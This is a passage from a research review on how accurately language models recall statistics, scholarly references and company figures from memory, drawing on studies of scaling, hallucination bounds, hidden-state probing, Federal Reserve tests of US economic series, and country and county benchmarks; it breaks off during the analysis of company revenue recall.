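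This line of work's direct evidence on public statistics is older and much less encouraging. In 2024, Radhakrishnan and colleagues checked the figures that two versions of Google's Gemma produced from memory, mostly in answer to questions about public statistics. The version with 7 billion parameters was right for 4.9% of 366 figures. The version with 27 billion did better, as the assumption predicts, but was still right for only 16.7% of 114.

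## What decides whether a model can recall a particular number?

The larger Gemma model did better than the smaller one but still got most figures wrong, so size alone isn't enough. How often the training text repeats a fact also matters. Even so, a model can fail to produce a fact it has stored.

### Repetition and model size

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured both effects using scholarly references, which are easy to check against databases of published work. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the records of real publications, and another model judged whether the reference was relevant. They multiplied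 the two results to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

The main analysis covers 16 "dense" models (models that use all their parameters for every token) with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Their scores roughly follow this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. S is a stand-in for how much of the training text concerns the topic, which outsiders can't measure directly. The formula gives these scores:

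| Model size | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 |

An 8-billion-parameter model therefore does about as well on a topic with a million works as a 70-billion-parameter model does on a topic with a thousand. This comparison exaggerates the importance of size relative to repetition, because the number of works on a topic is a poor measure of how often any single fact appears. A new paper mostly adds new facts, so when there are a thousand times as many papers, each fact appears much less than a thousand times as often.

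Citation counts are a closer measure, because each citation puts the paper in another reference list. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model could recall less cited papers.

The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.599). Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training, since models of the same size differed by up to 0.23 in quality. Within single families of models, the formula accounts for 74–94% of the variation, but each family had only three to six models.

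Smith and colleagues divide the curve into three regimes. In the floor regime, models fill in a template. The checking service could verify only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B. Eight of the model's nine references on political science were to one book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with varying publication years. Qwen3 8B listed a first author called Smith for all 24 topics.

In the ramp regime, answers improve steadily as the model gets larger and the topic more common. Many of these answers cite a real paper but have one detail wrong, such as the year or the journal.

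Gains flatten out in the ceiling regime. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, averaged 0.847. But DeepSeek scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take a model with about 50 trillion parameters (the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion), which would make scaling up an extremely expensive way to improve recall of obscure facts.

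It isn't clear how much of this applies to statistics. Smith and colleagues say they haven't tested numerical quantities, and their scoring is more forgiving than a test of numbers would be. A reference with everything right except the year still gets 0.70 for authenticity, whereas an unemployment rate with one wrong digit is wrong. The study is also correlational, since they didn't vary how often a topic appeared in training while holding the model fixed. The general pattern very likely holds for numbers too, but the coefficients would probably be different.

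### Facts that appear only once

The unemployment rate of one county in one month may appear in a single training document, or in none. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that facts like this lead to a minimum rate of hallucination in a model that has only learned to predict text, even if every sentence in the training text is correct.

The proof starts from the question of how many facts the training text is missing. Suppose the text consists of statements drawn at random from some source, each containing one fact. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of statements. If the result is 20%, about 20% of further statements from the same source would contain a fact that hasn't appeared yet.

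A well-calibrated model should therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements that aren't in its training text. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, nothing in the text distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones. There are far more false ones, so they receive nearly all of that 20%.

In the simplest version of the result, the following holds for at least 99% of training sets:

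hallucination rate ≥ MF − Mis − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

MF is the share of one-off facts, and Mis is the model's miscalibration, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. F is the number of true statements, H is the number of plausible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text has no errors, and that the model generates text without being asked a question. It also assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

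The third term can make this version useless. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so 300 × F/H is about 0.82, and the bound falls below zero unless nearly all the facts are one-offs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that works much better for such cases and also allows for questions and for abstention:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

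Here sr is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. Suppose a model trains on 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people who appear only once. Then sr is 0.20, 2/E is 2/364 ≈ 0.005, and the next term is about 0.015. A model with δ = 0 would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong if people asked about each person as often as that person appears in the training data.

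The bound would hold even if a model recalled all 20 million one-off facts perfectly, because those facts serve only to estimate how many people are missing from the text altogether.

The bound doesn't apply to facts that the training text repeats, so it gives no reason to expect a model to get the national unemployment rate wrong. County figures are closer to the arbitrary facts in the proof, but they aren't entirely arbitrary, because a county's rate in May is usually close to its rate in April. A model can therefore rule out most wrong answers without having seen the right one, though the last digit is much harder to infer.

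The bound also applies only to "base" models, before developers train them to act as assistants. Later training can teach a model to abstain, though this makes it somewhat less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucination entirely by responding "I don't know" to everything else.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that more training text alone can't eliminate hallucination as long as the model still generates statements it hasn't seen. One of Kalai and Vempala's weaker bounds had left open the possibility that more text would be enough, because that bound shrinks to zero as the text grows. Das and Srivastava's proof needs fewer assumptions, though it still assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

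Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained a very simple model, which predicts each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then trained small language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples extra times late in training cut hallucination by about 40% in one of these models, T5-small. This suggests that removing duplicates from training text, as developers routinely do, makes models less accurate on facts.

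However, these hallucination rates are for text that the models generated freely. Miao and Kearns separately measured answers to prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is", and the extra repetitions left accuracy on those roughly unchanged. Asking a chatbot for a specific figure is closer to using one of these prompts, so the 40% reduction may not help much.

### Stored but not recalled

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a fact is missing from the model's weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but couldn't produce. The researchers wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected more than 4 million responses from 13 models.

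To test whether a model had stored (or "encoded") a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money and stops just before the name of its bassist, Bobby Paterson. The model had to continue the passage or answer a question placed at the end of it. If more than half of its responses to either task were right, the fact counted as encoded.

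To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two asked, in different words, who the band's bassist was, and the other two named the bassist and asked for the band. The model had to get all four right more than half the time.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. But they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered without thinking, which means generating intermediate reasoning before the answer. With thinking, they failed to recall 11–12%. Smaller models more often lacked the fact altogether. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model hadn't encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

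The gap between encoding and recall is partly due to their definitions, since encoding requires only one success out of two and recall requires four out of four. The definitions can't explain why the gap is much larger for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most popular fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least popular fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the obscure ones. Repetition therefore seems to affect both whether a model stores a fact and how easily it can recall it.

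Thinking before answering let models trained to do so recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. They recovered only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded, which suggests that thinking mostly helps models reach stored facts and less often helps them work out new ones. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two reasons why thinking helps recall. Generating more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the tokens are, and generating related facts makes the right answer more likely. But false statements in the reasoning make a false final answer more likely.

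The 95–98% figure may not hold for time series. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because developers are likely to prioritize it in training, so even its least popular pages may be better represented than a typical statistical table. Models can also write about many subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. In *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), GPT-5-mini wrote roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and Wikipedia covered only 57% of the subjects in an audit sample.

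The encoding test would also be hard to adapt to a table. It works because about a hundred words on a Scottish band point to one fact, but in a table of unemployment rates, the text before the figure for September 1994 is nearly identical to the text before the figure for October. Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that change over time. A past unemployment rate is more or less fixed, but unlike a bassist's name, it belongs to a series of similar facts. Some of the statistics that models get wrong are probably in the weights, but nobody has shown what share.

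### Better estimates in the hidden states

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, studied the same problem by looking inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The study's main model, Llama 3 8B, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token. The last layer's hidden state determines the next token, but earlier layers may contain information that never reaches the answer.

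The researchers, who work at the Bank of England, gave the model prompts such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They recorded the hidden state of the last token at layer 25, where the method worked best, and fitted a linear model to predict the true statistic:

estimate = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

The h values are the hidden state, and fitting sets b and the weights w using examples with known answers. For the 3,142 US counties, the researchers fitted the linear model on some states and tested it on others, so it couldn't just learn the typical value for each state. They also tested it on 1,986 US companies and on regions of Europe.

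The linear model usually beat the language model's written answers. The written answers were as good or better for common statistics such as population, but much worse for rarer ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. Across the county and company data, the linear model's average advantage was 16 percentage points for both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. With about 50 known values, it beat the written answers on nearly all the statistics.

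These scores are rank correlations, which measure whether the estimates put counties in the right order, so a perfect score doesn't require any correct figures. When Buckmann and colleagues plotted the values, the written answers gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones. For other statistics, they clustered on a few values. The linear model's estimates didn't cluster, but they didn't reproduce the exact figures either.

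For most of the statistics, these results look like estimation rather than recall of stored figures. If the hidden states contained exact figures in some common format, a linear model fitted on several statistics should be able to extract another one, but this usually did worse than the written answers. For companies, a prompt with only the company's name worked about as well as one that also named the statistic, so the hidden state seems to describe the company in general. A linear model fitted only on state-level data could also beat the written answers for most county statistics. We would expect these results if the language model had learned which places are rich, rural or growing, and the linear model turned that into an estimate. The language model could still store figures in a form that a linear model can't extract.

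The comparison may also have been unfair, because the linear model had access to true values and the language model didn't. Buckmann and colleagues partly addressed this with a version that used no true values for the statistic in question. They trained it on the language model's own written answers for that statistic and the true values of other statistics, and it still beat the written answers by 7.2 percentage points on average. The written answers therefore leave out some information that the language model has. Chatbot users can't extract that information this way, because they see only the text.

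Thinking helped bring out the Wikipedia facts, but the results here were mixed. Buckmann and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, with the ordinary model it was built from. The reasoning model used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer instead of 8 and did not consistently do better, though it improved substantially on the three county statistics where the ordinary model was worst. While reasoning about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, it put the national rate at 3–4% and later at about 1.8%. A county estimate based on the wrong national rate may well be wrong too. Newer reasoning models may do better.

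### Why numbers may be harder than names

Numbers have several features that could make them harder to recall than other facts, though the evidence is mostly indirect.

How software splits a number into tokens may affect whether a model can recall it. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar problem with letters. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which reaches a model as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". A long number can also be split into several tokens, so the model may have to choose the first digits before it generates the last. This plausibly harms recall, but that is a conjecture. Kalai and Vempala point out that, in purely statistical terms, generating text one token at a time isn't in itself a source of error, because any set of probabilities for whole sentences can be written as probabilities for successive tokens.

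Interference between similar figures is probably more important. The training text may contain hundreds of sentences like "The unemployment rate in September 1994 was 5.9%" that differ only in the date and the value, and a model has to remember which value goes with which date.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that, in four models, the effect of changing the year in a question was mostly specific to the subject. The researchers measured how changing the year shifted a model's hidden states for some subjects, then applied the average shift to a new subject. In three of the models this reproduced only 21–26% of the effect of actually changing the year, and in the fourth it reproduced none. If the same is true of economic statistics, which the study doesn't establish, a model gets little help with unemployment in 1994 from what it has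 learned about inflation in 1994.

The clearest evidence of interference comes from tests of recall from the prompt rather than from the weights. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) gave 54 models sequences in which the same item took one value after another. When earlier values interfered with recall of a later one, 56% of the errors were earlier values of the same item, and 0.2% were values that had never appeared in the sequence. If recall from the weights fails in a similar way, a typical wrong unemployment rate would be the real rate for another month, which would be hard for a user to notice. The experiment doesn't show that recall from the weights does fail this way.

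Smith and colleagues suggest how interference could arise in the weights. A model has to represent far more facts than it has independent directions in its hidden states, so the facts overlap. Recalling one fact also partly activates others, and the model recalls the right one only if its signal is stronger than this noise. Repetition strengthens the signal, and a larger model has more directions, so its facts overlap less. This explanation fits the sigmoid in their data, though they say the data don't prove it. Their calculation treats the directions as nearly random. Facts about the same series in neighboring months probably overlap more than that, which would make them harder to separate, but this is also conjecture.

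Finally, training gives no partial credit for a near miss. Kalai and colleagues give the standard training objective as minimizing the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model assigns to the text that actually appeared. Suppose the text gives a rate of 5.9%, and two models each assign that figure a probability of 30%. One spreads the remaining 70% over 5.8% and 6.0%, and the other over 1.0% and 12.0%. Both receive the same penalty, −log₂ 0.3 ≈ 1.7 bits, although the first model's mistakes would be much less serious.

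This follows from the formula, but it is less certain that it makes recall worse in practice, because models also learn approximate sizes in other ways. The training text contains rounded figures, forecasts and revisions, which make values near the right one more probable. This helps a model avoid absurd answers, but it also makes the exact figure harder to pick out. For GDP, it may lead a model to blend several vintages into one number.

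## How accurately do models recall economic and regional statistics?

National statistics such as US unemployment should be among the easiest numbers for a model to recall, because so many news stories repeat them. In the most detailed test of this, a Federal Reserve study, Crane and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without search, for quarterly values of four US series from the 1940s onward: the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation over the past four quarters, growth in real GDP, and growth in industrial production (the output of factories, mines and utilities). They compared the answers with the fully revised official figures.

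In early attempts the model often gave a range or no answer, so the researchers told it to reason step by step and always give a single number. The results therefore show how accurate the model's numbers are when it must give one, but not how often it would give one without that instruction.

Some of these answers are more like educated guesses than memories. In a sample response from Crane and colleagues' slides, the model estimates GDP growth for the last quarter of 1945, although the official quarterly series for real GDP only starts in 1947. It bases the estimate on the end of the war, cuts in government spending and pent-up consumer demand, narrows the range to between −2% and −5%, and gives −3.5%.

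### Unemployment and inflation against growth

The table gives the model's typical error (RMSE) in percentage points.

| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0.67 | 1.41 | 4.37 | 14.66 |
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1960s | 0.11 | 0.38 | 3.12 | 7.41 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1980s | 0.12 | 0.91 | 2.36 | 5.25 |
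| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2000s | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.28 | 2.77 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

The model's unemployment figures for recent decades are very good. The rate fell from nearly 10% to under 4% during the 2010s, or about 0.16 points a quarter, so an error of 0.07 points means the model usually had the right value for the right quarter. For GDP growth, an error of 1.07 points is large, since growth averaged only a little over 2% in that decade. The model's GDP estimates followed booms and recessions, and their correlation with the official figures was about 0.79 with the pandemic left out. But the model missed many of the quarter-to-quarter swings in GDP growth and almost all of those in industrial production.

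The main reason is probably that unemployment changes more slowly than growth. Suppose a model remembers a series only vaguely and gives roughly the average of three neighboring quarters. If unemployment was 5.9%, 6.0% and 6.1%, the average is exactly right for the middle quarter. If growth was 1%, 4% and 1%, the average is 2%, two points too low for the middle quarter.

The size of the errors also depends on how each series is defined. Inflation over four quarters is smooth because each value shares three of its four quarters with the next. The two growth series are annualized, so they show how much output would grow in a year at that quarter's pace. This makes each figure, and each error, about four times as large as it would be for the quarter alone. An error of 1.07 points in annualized GDP growth is only about 0.27 points of growth in the quarter itself. That doesn't help someone who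 asks a chatbot for the growth rate, though, because US news stories usually report the annualized figure.

Some errors were consistently in one direction. The model's inflation figures for years before the 1990s were often half a point to a point too high, mostly because it missed the periods when inflation was low. Its GDP growth figures for the 1980s onward were about 0.3 points too high. Its industrial production estimates were too low for every decade before 2000, by almost four points for the 1950s, and somewhat too high afterwards.

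The larger errors in early decades may be partly due to a lack of text from before the internet. But the US economy was also more volatile before the mid-1980s, and a model that smoothed every decade in the same way would make larger errors in the volatile ones, so Crane and colleagues don't choose between these explanations.

Errors roughly doubled in the year before the cutoff, plausibly because there was less text about recent months. But the researchers measured the increase over windows of six quarters, and they warn of a "small sample" in their slides.

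All these errors are for the mean of ten answers. If the answers varied as much in the 2010s as they did overall, a single answer about GDP growth would have had a typical error of about 1.3 points instead of 1.07. Lopez-Lira and colleagues (2025) found more accurate recall of economic statistics, and Crane and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the model or the wording of the questions.

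### A blend of first prints and revisions

News stories mostly report the first print of GDP growth, so the model might recall first prints more accurately than revised figures. When Crane and colleagues explicitly asked for first prints, the typical error for the 2010s was 0.55 points, about half the error for revised figures. But for the 1980s and 1990s, the model was slightly worse on first prints.

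The researchers then examined which vintage the model's answers resembled. They used data from 1980 to 2019 to find the weighted average of the two published figures that best predicted the model's estimate. When they had asked for the fully revised figure, the result was:

estimate ≈ 0.41 × first print + 0.59 × revised figure

A model with perfect recall would put a weight of 1 on one figure and 0 on the other. Suppose the first print for a quarter was 3.0% and the agency later revised it to 2.0%. The formula gives 0.41 × 3.0 + 0.59 × 2.0 ≈ 2.4%, which matches neither figure. When the researchers asked for the first print, the weights were 0.66 and 0.34, which gives about 2.7%. Specifying the first print helps a little, but it moves the expected answer by only about a quarter of a percentage point when the correct answers are a full point apart.

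The formula describes only a tendency. The model's estimates typically differed from it by about 1.4 points, so other errors are usually larger than those from mixing initial and revised figures. The formula also doesn't show that the model blends the two figures within a single answer. Each estimate is the mean of ten answers, and the weights summarize 160 quarters, so the model may sometimes have given the initial figure and sometimes the revised one.

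Either way, the likely cause is the training text. An article that mentions GDP growth in some past quarter often doesn't state which vintage it uses, and may not even have a clear date. A user who asks for a particular vintage may not get it.

### Do later quarters affect the answer?

The model's GDP estimates vary much less than the official figures. A more flexible version of the same calculation predicts that when both vintages of the official figures show growth of −6%, the model's estimate will be about −4.3%. Deep recessions therefore tend to look milder in the model's answers than they were.

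This could happen if the model mixes each quarter with its neighbors, including later ones. Mixing in later quarters is a particular problem for economists who test a model's forecasting by asking it to make predictions as of a past date. If the model's memory of early 2008 includes information from late 2008, its forecast will look better than it should, which is called look-ahead bias.

To test for it, Crane and colleagues asked for the first print of GDP growth again, and told the model not to use data from later quarters. For each quarter t, they calculated two numbers:

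ε(t) = actual growth in quarter t − the model's estimate

ω(t+1) = actual growth in the next quarter − what forecasters expected

The expectations came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of US economists. The second number is therefore the surprise in the next quarter's growth, which is roughly the part that nobody could have predicted. The test uses the surprise because a good economist can partly predict next quarter's growth from this quarter's data, and a model could do the same without using later data. If the model's estimates tend to be too high just before growth beats expectations, it is probably using later data.

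A simple comparison found no relationship between the model's growth estimate for the current quarter and growth in the next quarter. After the researchers controlled for growth in the current quarter and the two before it, and for forecasters' expectations, a relationship appeared in both 1960–1989 and 1990–2024 (excluding 2020). When growth in the next quarter was one point higher than expected, the model's estimate for the current quarter was about 0.27 points higher in the earlier period and about 0.16 points higher in the later one.

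Crane and colleagues rightly call this evidence preliminary. The simple comparison didn't find smoothing, though it should have if smoothing were the main source of error. The relationship was also absent when they analyzed all the years from 1960 to 2024 together, including 2020. And the test assumes that the forecasters made good use of the information they had. If the model could forecast better than they did, it could have predicted some of what surprised them. The researchers find this unlikely, because a model that could forecast that well would hardly make predictable mistakes about the current quarter.

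They also asked the model to forecast each series one quarter ahead using only information available at the time. The errors for 1995–2019 were only modestly larger than when the model could use everything it had learned. Perhaps it was using later data despite the instruction, or perhaps its recall of these series adds little to a sensible forecast. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) also found signs that several newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, don't fully follow an instruction to ignore later events when they forecast the US economy.

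### Which figures were already out?

A simulated forecaster also needs to know which statistics were available on a given day. Crane and colleagues tested this with 13 monthly US indicators. For each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014, they told the model it was 5 p.m. on that date and asked for the latest month with published data. They repeated each question ten times.

The model was usually within a couple of days of the right release date. In early January 2015, it confidently treated the unemployment rate for December 2014 as already published. The Bureau of Labor Statistics normally publishes the rate on the first Friday of the month, but that month it did so on 9 January, a week later than usual.

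Small mistakes like this add up when someone needs several indicators at once. The researchers counted a day as a problem if, for at least one indicator, more than half of the ten answers cited data that hadn't been published yet. This happened on 20.2% of days, although no single indicator passed that threshold on more than 7% of days.

The model more often made the opposite mistake, citing old data when newer figures were available. Some responses included the explanation that it was being "conservative". When the researchers told it to treat both mistakes as equally bad, its answers about construction spending improved, but those about consumer prices got worse.

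### Do newer models do better?

Nobody seems to have repeated the full Federal Reserve test on a model from 2026. In the closest newer test, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 and other models multiple-choice questions about dated US facts, including monthly values of 12 economic series, scored against the first published figure. One question, about inflation in June 2023, has the options 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. The options are about as far apart as the series typically moves in a month, so a rough idea of the level isn't enough to pick the right one.

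Someone who knew only the previous month's value could do well by choosing the option nearest to it. This strategy worked for 47% of the numerical questions, so Qian and colleagues left those out of the main score. GPT-5 got 76% of the rest right, compared with about 27% for guessing.

This is strong evidence that GPT-5 retains many monthly figures quite precisely, but it can't be compared directly with the errors of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because recognizing a number in a list is easier than producing it. Only about half of the scored questions concerned economic series, and the rest were about share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions.

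Two other results fit what Crane and colleagues found. Telling GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the previous month barely changed its accuracy. Accuracy can also start to decline long before a model's cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B, whose official cutoff is December 2023, did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021.

### Rich countries and poor countries

The United States is a favorable case, since so much of the web is about it. In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics on about 200 countries. The statistics included population, unemployment, maternal mortality and carbon dioxide emissions per person. They measured error as the difference between the model's answer and the World Bank's figure, divided by the larger of the two. If a country has 10 million people, answers of 5 million and 20 million both have an error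 of 0.5.

The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. An error of 0.461 means the answer is either a little over half or almost twice the true value. The average rose from 0.346 for rich countries to 0.480 for the poorest income group. Errors were lowest for rich countries in 95% of the models and highest for the poorest in 90%. The 2023 models did poorly overall, and even the best had an average error of 0.19.

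The choice of statistics probably explains some of the gap. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a guess of 100% is usually right. Emissions per person in the poorest countries are tiny, so an answer of 0.2 tonnes instead of 0.1 has an error of 0.5, even though it is off by only 0.1 tonnes. But most of the statistics showed gaps between regions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

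WorldBench also found that responses mentioning the World Bank were no more accurate than the others, even though the World Bank's database contained the correct figures. The 650 responses that mentioned it had an average error of 0.465, which is a reason to be wary when an answer names a source.

*Remember This Event That Year?* (Beniwal, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tested models on yearly national statistics from the website Our World in Data, using multiple-choice questions such as what France's GDP per capita was in 2011. With four options, the best of 12 models, Llama 3 70B, got 40% right. GPT-4 got 29% right but declined to answer 36% of the questions, so it was right on about 45% of those it answered.

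### The gap in 2026

Much stronger models still recall statistics far more accurately for some countries than for others. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics in Nigeria, such as the fertility rate, and adapted them for the United Kingdom and the United States. An AI grader accepted rounding differences but not materially different figures. Asked in English, the three strongest models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) got 66–79% right for the UK and the US, but 28–29% for Nigeria.

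Even the Nigerian score overstates how well the models recall figures. Eleven of the questions are about the statistical system, such as what an abbreviation stands for, and the eight models tested averaged 59.8% on those. They averaged 8.6% on the 81 questions from Nigeria's 2024 health survey. However, the three sets of questions aren't perfectly matched, because some Nigerian questions had no direct British or American equivalent. The Nigerian result also depends heavily on whether a model learned the health survey's tables, because so many of the questions come from that survey.

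Afolabi and colleagues argue that the models' poor recall of the survey isn't due to its being too recent, because the models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census, where 9.2% of their answers were right. This is weak evidence, though, because only three questions use that census.

In their second, more convincing test, they asked Claude Opus 5 about all 54 African countries, with 5,358 questions on statistics and more than 1,300 on culture and politics. It got 96% of the culture questions and 98% of the politics questions right, but only 26% of the statistics questions. Someone who tested the model only on capitals and presidents would conclude that it is very reliable on Africa, and might then trust its figure for infant mortality.

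Afolabi and colleagues think the reason is that these statistics mostly appear in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. This would explain why a model can recall facts about a country's politics but not its statistics. It doesn't fully explain the gap between countries, because the World Bank publishes the same tables for Norway as for Chad. That gap is more likely to exist because journalists, researchers and officials repeat British and American figures far more often in ordinary text, which fits the evidence that repetition helps recall. Repetition doesn't explain everything either, because the models did equally well on the US and the UK even though there is far more text about the US.

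They also conclude that larger models don't help, which seems too strong. On the Nigerian questions in English, the two models with 8 billion parameters got 11% and 15% right. The three best models scored roughly twice as high, so scale helps, but they still got most of the figures wrong.

Accuracy also drops when people ask in a less common language. Across all eight models, accuracy on British statistics fell from 49% in English to 28% in Yorùbá, one of Nigeria's main languages. On Nigerian statistics, it fell from 20% to 11%. The drop was much smaller for the strongest models, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 answered questions about the UK and the US almost as accurately in Nigerian languages as in English.

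Tests of other kinds of facts show a similar pattern. *TiEBe* (2025), which covers notable events, found that models recalled more about countries with higher GDP and human development. *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts from Wikipedia, found that every family of models did worst on Africa and Asia. Accuracy isn't guaranteed for rich countries either. *StatGPT* by Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) includes the International Monetary Fund's tests of chatbots on growth in the G7, which also raised concerns about accuracy.

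### Counties

Models recall figures for small places poorly, even in the United States. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested 13 models and model configurations on questions about US counties. The numerical questions covered 180 counties, split equally between urban, suburban and rural areas, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 2% of the official figure. Without search, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), answered 12.8% of these questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 6.2%. On non-numerical questions about local news and community life, the same two models scored 52.5% and 47.0%.

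These scores would be higher with more familiar statistics. The questions include the share of cropland that farmers fertilized in 2022 and the number of mining businesses without employees per 1,000 residents. Very few people have written about either figure for a particular county. By contrast, Buckmann and colleagues found that a much smaller model gave the exact population of many counties. The tolerance is also strict for some questions. If the average commute is 25 minutes, the answer has to be within half a minute.

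Most of the models answered nearly all the numerical questions. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a figure every time, while the older GPT-4o answered only 39.8% of the questions, often responding that it didn't know. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the same accuracy, even though GPT-4.1 answered more questions.

In Gao and colleagues' numerical results, accuracy within Alibaba's Qwen3 family generally rose with model size, from 3.1% at 8 billion parameters to 4.0% at 14 billion, 4.9% at 32 billion and 6.6% at 235 billion. The exception was a model with 30 billion parameters that uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, which scored 2.2%. The differences between neighboring sizes are within the margin of error, but the overall trend is what we would expect if larger models store more rare facts. This weakly contradicts Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the problem lies in the design of current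 models and that larger ones don't reliably do better. However, at this rate of improvement, a model would have to be enormously larger to recall most county statistics.

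## How accurately do models recall company accounts and market prices?

Company accounts should be hard to recall because there are thousands of listed companies, and each has a different revenue figure (its total sales) for every year. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked language models 197,011 questions about yearly revenue between 1980 and 2022 for 17,621 companies on US stock exchanges. The sample includes companies that later went bankrupt or left the stock market.

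The questions were about as plain as a user's would be. Each began "What was the revenue of", followed by a company and a financial year. An answer within 10% of the true figure counted as right, and a figure further off counted as a hallucination. The remaining answers contained no figure.

Llama-3-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, recalled 2017 figures correctly for 54.17% of companies, but 1995 figures for only 6.32%. The web had far less financial writing in 1995 to repeat a company's figures, which may help explain the gap. US companies' filings have been freely available online since 1995 in a government database called EDGAR, but a filing there doesn't necessarily reach the training text. Changes in the mix of companies don't explain the trend, because it also appeared among 430 companies with figures for all 43 years.

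Shah and colleagues show GPT-4o's yearly results only as a curve, but their statistical analysis allows a rough comparison. It implies that GPT-4o was right about 72% of the time and Llama-3-70B about 54% for a company with an average number of shareholders on the trading app Robinhood, in a baseline year between 2018 and 2020. The smaller GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B scored about 25% and 22%.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, did no better than GPT-4o, although it gave fewer wrong figures for very recent years. This is a little surprising, because it was OpenAI's largest model at the time and larger models reliably did better in other tests. The researchers could afford to ask it only 8,600 questions, or 200 for each year, which is too few to show a modest gain in any single year.

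The four main models also did worse on 2021 and 2022 than on 2018–2020. Shah and colleagues don't explain this, but it looks like the decline before the cutoff that other studies have found, since these models all had cutoffs in 2023. An annual report normally repeats the previous year's revenue, so by the cutoffs a 2019 figure had appeared in more documents than a 2022 figure.

### Larger companies get more right answers and more wrong ones

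The models did much better on large companies. To measure this, the researchers fitted the following equation, where p is the probability of a right answer and market value is the total value of a company's shares:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀(market value) + an adjustment for the year

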